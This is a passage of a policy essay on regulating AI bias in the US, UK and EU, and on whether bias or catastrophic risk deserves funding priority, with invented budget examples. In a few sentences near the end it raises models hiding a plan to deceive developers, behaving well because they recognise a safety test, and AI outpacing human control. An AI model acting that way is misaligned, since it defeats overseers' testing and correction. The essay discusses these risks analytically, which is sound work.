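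Their argument closely resembles xAI's against Colorado. If training a model is protected expression, a state can't easily require less biased output, and the FTC can't easily require more "accurate" output. A court could still treat the two differently. The government has more power to prevent misleading claims about products than to control opinions, and Colorado was regulating decisions about jobs and loans.

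Comments on the FTC's policy statement closed on 31 July. A month later, the Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal, and the agency does not appear to have adopted it since. Even if adopted, the statement would only announce how the agency reads the law, and a company could still contest that reading in court.

### What "accurate" means when the record is biased

The FTC's proposal treats accuracy and bias reduction as competing goals. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) argues that bias in historical data itself causes inaccuracy. Whether the goals conflict depends on what a company compares the output with and how it tries to reduce the bias.

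Suppose 1,000 people from one group applied for a job and 300 of them could have done it well. Prejudiced managers hired 150 of those 300 and nobody else. The table compares three models that choose from the same 1,000 people.

| Model | Agrees with the managers' decisions | Right about who could do the job |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the managers | 100% | 85% |
| Also selects 90 capable people whom they rejected | 91% | 94% |
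| Also selects 90 of the rejected people at random | 91% | About 79% |

The first model matches the managers' decisions perfectly but misses half of the capable people. The second matches them less closely but is better at picking capable people. The third supports the FTC's concern, because it selects 90 extra people, as the second does, but about 74 of them couldn't do the work. The company can't use the record of the managers' decisions to tell the second model from the third, since both disagree with it in 90 cases. It needs other evidence, such as a work test that applicants take regardless of what the managers thought of them.

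The three free speech groups make a similar distinction. They consider accuracy easy to define for a medical model that researchers can check against known diagnoses, and harder to define for a model that evaluates job applicants. They call the idea of accuracy incoherent for a language model as a whole. Individual claims in its answers can be right or wrong, but the model learns patterns in text rather than facts about the world, and developers have to make further choices to turn it into a useful chatbot, so there is no unaltered, truthful version for them to restore. This argument is persuasive about a model's general behaviour, but it doesn't excuse a false answer to a factual question when the FTC could find the correct answer.

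### Europe's delay and the use of sensitive data

The European Union has postponed the duties its 2024 AI Act places on high-risk systems, from August 2026 to December 2027, rather than repealing them. The Act covers many of the same decisions as Colorado's first law, including hiring, credit, education and public benefits. Developers of these systems will have to examine their data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, and correct them. Until then, people in Europe have to rely mainly on existing discrimination and data protection law, much as people in Colorado do.

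European data protection law makes it hard to check a system for ethnic bias, because it forbids companies to process data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation, with limited exceptions. The AI Act adds an exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems. To use it, a developer must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. The developer must also restrict access to the data, not pass it to anyone else, and delete it once the bias is corrected. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems. Sex and age do not have this special protection, so developers can test for those biases more easily.

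The main alternative is to guess. American investigators who lack records of race often infer it from people's surnames and addresses, a method the FTC criticizes for its high error rates. Such errors, which real records would avoid, can also hide discrimination. Suppose a lender approves 60% of one group and 40% of another group of the same size. If the method assigns a fifth of each group to the other, regardless of whether the lender approved them, the measured rates will be 56% and 44%, and a gap of 20 percentage points will look like 12.

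But people have reason to fear those records. Dutch officials used nationality in choosing which parents to investigate for benefits fraud, and a file compiled to check for bias could serve the same purpose if someone kept or misused it. The AI Act's rules on access and deletion reduce that risk, but they make it harder to recheck a system later. A developer that deletes the data after fixing a bias would have to collect it again to check whether the bias had returned, as it did in Amsterdam.

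## The dispute over whether bias or catastrophic risk deserves priority

Colorado's critics objected to the cost of preventing bias and its effect on speech. Others argue that AI poses far worse dangers than bias, and in February 2025 the British government set its priorities on roughly that basis. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would not focus on bias.

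### Why Britain took bias out of the institute's remit

In *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the House of Commons technology committee that he wanted the institute to study serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He reasoned that AI had clearly become more capable over the previous 18 months in the areas that matter most to national security, and he thought the new remit matched what the public expected of such a body. His department would deal with bias through its work on checking AI systems and through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition for ways to reduce discrimination.

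It is unclear how much the institute gave up. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. But The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that when Rishi Sunak set it up in 2023, he promised it would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to the most extreme. If Hogarth was right, the government withdrew a promise to study bias but ended little actual work on it. That still matters, because if bias had stayed in the institute's remit, Parliament could have asked why it had done so little about it.

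Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told The Independent that he couldn't tell whether the government still had a plan for the harms it had dropped. He warned that neglecting bias could turn the public against AI. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, criticized the shift to security itself. The government's renamed institute was to work with the defence ministry's laboratory, and AI Now argued that the most advanced models are vulnerable to cyberattack and so create security risks when armed forces use them.

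The government's answer to Birtwistle is that other bodies already deal with discrimination. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records a minister saying in October 2025 that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them, under laws that include equality legislation. This division of labour is reasonable, because whether a hiring tool discriminates depends heavily on how an employer uses it, and the National Physical Laboratory tested the police face search without the AI Security Institute's help. But the data protection regulator learned of the bias in that search more than a year after police chiefs did, so regulators can't be relied on to find such problems by themselves.

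The funding also differed greatly. The Fairness Innovation Challenge offered up to £400,000 when it opened in 2023. The institute's budget is about $80 million a year, based on a comparison in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The challenge is not all the government spends on bias, but it was the only scheme Kyle named.

### The American instructions of March 2025

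A few weeks later, the US standards institute, NIST, changed its instructions to outside partners of the American AI Safety Institute. Citing Wired, Smith (2025) writes in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It’s Science* that NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of partners. It told them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias", an aim that federal purchasing rules later adopted. Biometric Update describes a broader instruction, to remove all three terms from their objectives.

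Britain narrowed its institute's work to the gravest risks. The American instructions instead removed both safety and fairness in favor of economic competitiveness, which they listed as a goal.

The partners' group has since moved further in this direction. In May 2026, NIST renamed it the Artificial Intelligence Consortium, dropping "safety" from the name, and said it would focus on innovation and adoption (The National, 2026). Its six task groups will still work on measuring and evaluating AI.

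### What the two bodies do now

Britain's AI Security Institute is now part of the Cabinet Office. It says it has more than 100 technical staff, who evaluate risks to national security and public safety and develop safeguards and ways to keep models under control. It still does some research on social questions, including a large recent study of how chatbots persuade people.

Its American counterpart is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST says the center makes voluntary testing agreements with developers and focuses on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The US Department of Commerce used the same phrase in 2025, when the center had a different name.

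The center has few resources for this work. ABC News reports that it has no permanent leader and receives $10 million a year, an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Very little of any money that bias work in the United States has lost to catastrophic risk can therefore have gone to the center. It stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and two former officials said the government had asked its staff to report informally to the White House. It still issues some guidance, and on 24 November 2026 it asked for comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" is the Trump administration's term for AI, and "uplift" is the extra ability a person gains by using it, for example to build a weapon.

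### The 2023 letter and the reply

The dispute predates both decisions. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, urged laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They asked whether people should risk losing control of civilization to machines that might outsmart and replace them.

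Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades*, replied to the letter within days with Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The letter had cited their earlier paper on the dangers of language models, and they objected to how it used the paper. In their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter* (2023), they accused the signatories of ignoring harm that was already happening. They wrote that companies were exploiting workers and taking data without permission, that synthetic text and images reproduced oppression, and that a few firms were gaining power over everyone else. They thought talk of powerful digital minds hid the people responsible, because harm comes from what companies choose to build and sell.

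Both sides supported watermarks on synthetic media. The signatories also wanted independent audits and liability for harm caused by AI, and Gebru and her colleagues wanted companies to disclose their training data. They disagreed more deeply about the purpose of the rules. The signatories wanted time to make very powerful systems safe, while Gebru and her colleagues wanted to hold companies to account for the systems they already had.

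### The case for present harms

Detroit police jailed Robert Williams after a false face match, and Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Nobody has to estimate the probability of these harms, because they have already happened. The people harmed have claims against particular institutions, and a government that tells them to wait while it studies a hypothetical disaster asks them to bear a burden for everyone else's benefit.

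The remedies can also be cheap and easy to check. The maker of the hospital algorithm removed most of the measured bias by changing what the algorithm predicted. A funder who pays for such work can see within a year or two whether it helped. By contrast, nobody can observe a catastrophe that research prevented, so a programme that achieves nothing may look as successful as one that saves millions of lives.

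Gebru and Torres took the argument further in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). They said that engineers can test a system built for a defined task but can't properly test one that is supposed to do everything, so the answer to both bias and catastrophic risk is to build systems for defined tasks. The point about testing is serious, but it gives governments little guidance on general models that companies have already released. It might still justify keeping those models out of hospitals and welfare offices.

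### The case for preventing catastrophe

The argument for prioritizing catastrophic risk starts with the scale and permanence of the harm. A biased screening tool can deny thousands of people a job interview, but a court or an engineer can later stop it. An engineered pandemic could kill millions, and if people permanently lost control of AI systems, they could not correct the mistake. Some harm from bias is also permanent, as when a patient dies waiting for care, but society can still do better next time.

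Researchers found the fault in the hospital algorithm by studying patients it had already failed. That method can't be used for a disaster that must not happen even once, so safeguards against it have to be in place beforehand.

Fears of AI catastrophe are much harder to dismiss as science fiction than they were in 2023. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports a letter from the AI Security Institute to Prime Minister Andy Burnham. The institute wrote that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and that systems that improve themselves without people had "come a lot closer in recent months". It believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though it "remain[ed] highly uncertain". It had no reliable evidence that current safety methods would work on much more capable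 systems.

The institute admits its uncertainty, but an uncertain risk can still be large. Burnham also said that damage had already occurred, with more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. He said there was evidence that AI had helped with one that forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline. Such an attack harms people who depend on benefits, who are also the people harmed by a biased fraud model, so "present harms" and "security risks" overlap.

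British ministers now speak about both concerns. In the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), said the government's responsibility began with protecting people from new social harms, and gave the ban on AI-made intimate images as an example, before turning to the security institute. In the United States, campaigners against bias spend much of their effort opposing a government that has abandoned disparate impact, rather than arguing with people who fear extinction.

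### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Gebru and her colleagues had implied that attention is limited and that frightening predictions use it up. Hoes and Gilardi tested part of this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025), using three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI. Participants then reported how worried they were about different risks.

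The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Every group worried more about immediate harms than about existential ones. Because the researchers assigned the headlines at random, existing differences between readers can't easily explain the result. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, that reading about one danger makes people care less about another.

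The experiment provides little evidence about budgets or laws. A participant can call both risks very serious, but a minister who gives £1 million to one can't give the same £1 million to the other. The experiment also measured the effect of a few headlines, not of years in which newspapers and party leaders talk mostly about extinction. Officials may also respond to industry or security agencies more than to public concern. Britain didn't need the public to stop caring about bias before dropping it from the institute's remit.

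The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to look for bias, and developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, which suggests that a law can address both concerns. However, legislators later postponed the duties on high-risk systems, while those on general models have applied since August 2025. The delay had more to do with the burden on business and missing technical standards than with fear of extinction, so it only weakly supports the distraction claim.

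Surveys show that many people worry about bias but that it is seldom their main worry. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

| Extremely or very concerned about | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% |
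| AI causing job losses | 56% | 25% |

Equal shares of the two groups worried about bias, but the share worried about job losses was more than twice as high among the public. Pew did not ask about loss of control or mass casualties, so its survey doesn't show how people rank bias against those risks. It also collected the answers before the events that alarmed Burnham. Kyle's claim about public expectations is also hard to test with these figures, because someone who worries about bias can still expect a security institute to work on weapons.

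### Dividing one research budget

Surveys of what people fear are not enough for a funder to decide how to divide its money. Suppose a government has £10 million to split between auditing public agencies' systems for bias and researching catastrophic misuse, for example by testing whether a model helps someone make a pathogen. The figures that follow are invented.

The usual starting point is to multiply the size of a harm by the change in its probability. Say an audit costs £250,000, one in four finds a fault that the agency can correct, and each correction spares 2,000 people a needless fraud investigation. The full budget would pay for 40 audits and spare 20,000 people. Now say there is a 1% chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills a million people, and that £10 million of research would lower the chance by a hundredth of itself, to 0.99%. That saves 100 lives on average:

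1,000,000 × (0.0100 − 0.0099) = 100

Anyone who thinks one death is worse than 200 needless investigations should then fund the misuse research, and most people would. But if the research lowered the chance by only one part in 10,000, it would save one life on average, while the audits would prevent 20,000 needless investigations. Many people would then prefer the audits. The choice depends on how much the research reduces the risk, which nobody knows how to measure.

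Experts' estimates of the risk itself are not much firmer. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. Another group of researchers, asked about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%, even though one cause of a disaster can't be more likely than the disaster from all causes. Many researchers take the danger seriously, but their estimates are too rough to multiply with confidence.

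Multiplying probability by stakes also gives odd results when the stakes are extreme. A one-in-ten-million reduction in the chance of extinction would save 800 of today's 8 billion people on average, and vastly more if future generations count. A funder who accepted every such calculation would never pay for a bias audit, however thin the evidence for the reduction. Many philosophers consider this a flaw in how the method handles very small probabilities. The objection is weaker against work on risks that experts put at several percent.

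A funder can also ask which problem others neglect. The first million pounds in a field usually achieves more than the hundredth, because researchers do the most promising work first. Suppose that within each field, every doubling of total spending brings the same benefit, and that a doubling for misuse is worth three times as much as one for audits. The funder then does the most good by bringing total spending, including other people's money, as close as possible to three pounds on misuse for every pound on audits.

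| Others already spend on audits | Others already spend on misuse | New money for audits | New money for misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20m | £30m | £0 | £10m |
| £20m | £70m | £5m | £5m |
| £20m | £90m | £10m | £0 |

The funder thinks misuse is three times as important in every row, but in the last row it should spend the whole £10 million on audits. Deciding which problem is worse doesn't settle which should get the next pound, and people in this dispute often answer only the first question.

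Catastrophic risk used to be much more neglected than bias, which was a strong argument for giving it priority. In 2022 the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that about 400 people worldwide worked directly on preventing an AI catastrophe. The British institute alone now has more than 100 technical staff, while American agencies have stopped enforcing disparate-impact rules and Colorado has repealed its requirement for yearly assessments. These changes may have strengthened the case for prioritising bias, at least for public money, though neither field has a reliable count of its total spending.

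Some people reject the idea of adding up benefits. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin called rights "trumps", meaning that a government may not override them just because most people would gain. On this view, a city may not run a fraud model that discriminates, even if the savings would pay for research that saves lives. British police forces made this kind of trade when they gave up a fairer match threshold to get more leads.

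A right not to suffer discrimination limits what the city may do, but it doesn't settle how to divide a research budget. People also have a right to life, and European human rights law requires states to take reasonable steps against serious threats to it that they know about. The right against discrimination is more useful as a reason why an agency should have to audit its own system as a condition of using it. The system's budget would then cover the audit, leaving more of the £10 million for research on misuse. This works only where the law requires audits. Elsewhere, research money may be the only funding available for them.

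The last test is who bears the harm. Bias often falls on people who are already poor or belong to minorities, and many people think a government should give their losses extra weight. If the funder counted each needless investigation three times, the 20,000 would count as 60,000, and someone would prefer the misuse research only if they thought a death was worse than 600 investigations. Most people would still think so. Extra weight changes the decision only when the two options were already close. Poor people would probably also suffer most in a pandemic. But wealthy and powerful people have a personal reason to prevent a pandemic and much less reason to fix a welfare model, so bias may need a protected share of public money even if it is the smaller problem.

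### Where the two kinds of work overlap

Prunkl and Whittlestone argued in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) that dividing the field into present and future problems poorly describes researchers' disagreements. Much of the technical work supports their view. The hospital algorithm predicted cost when its users wanted to find sick patients. It optimized a measurable stand-in for the intended goal, and people who fear catastrophe worry about the same fault in far more powerful systems.

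Inspecting models for bias and for catastrophic risk also involves some of the same problems. Claude 4 Sonnet's stated reasons left out race in hiring tests, and a model's stated reasons could also leave out a plan to deceive its developers. Language models can recognize a bias test, and they might behave well in a safety test because they recognize it. Karvonen and Marks reduced hiring bias by editing a model's internal activations, a technique that grew out of research on making advanced models safe. Better tools for reading what happens inside a model would help with both kinds of inspection, as would laws that gave independent researchers access to the model.

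But a system that does what its owner intends can still discriminate, because the owner may not care whether it does. Amazon's engineers abandoned their biased hiring tool, but another company might have kept it, and no advance in controlling models would have protected the women it marked down. Fear of catastrophe can also lead governments to restrict powerful models to a few closely supervised companies, the concentration of power that Gebru and her colleagues opposed.

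Even with shared tools, organizations still have to choose where to put money and staff. An audit of a welfare model needs data on applicants' ethnicity, caseworkers who can recheck old files and a lawyer who knows discrimination law. A test of whether a model helps people make a pathogen needs biologists and a secure laboratory. A machine learning engineer could work on either but not on both at once, and the American center's budget for all its work is $10 million a year.
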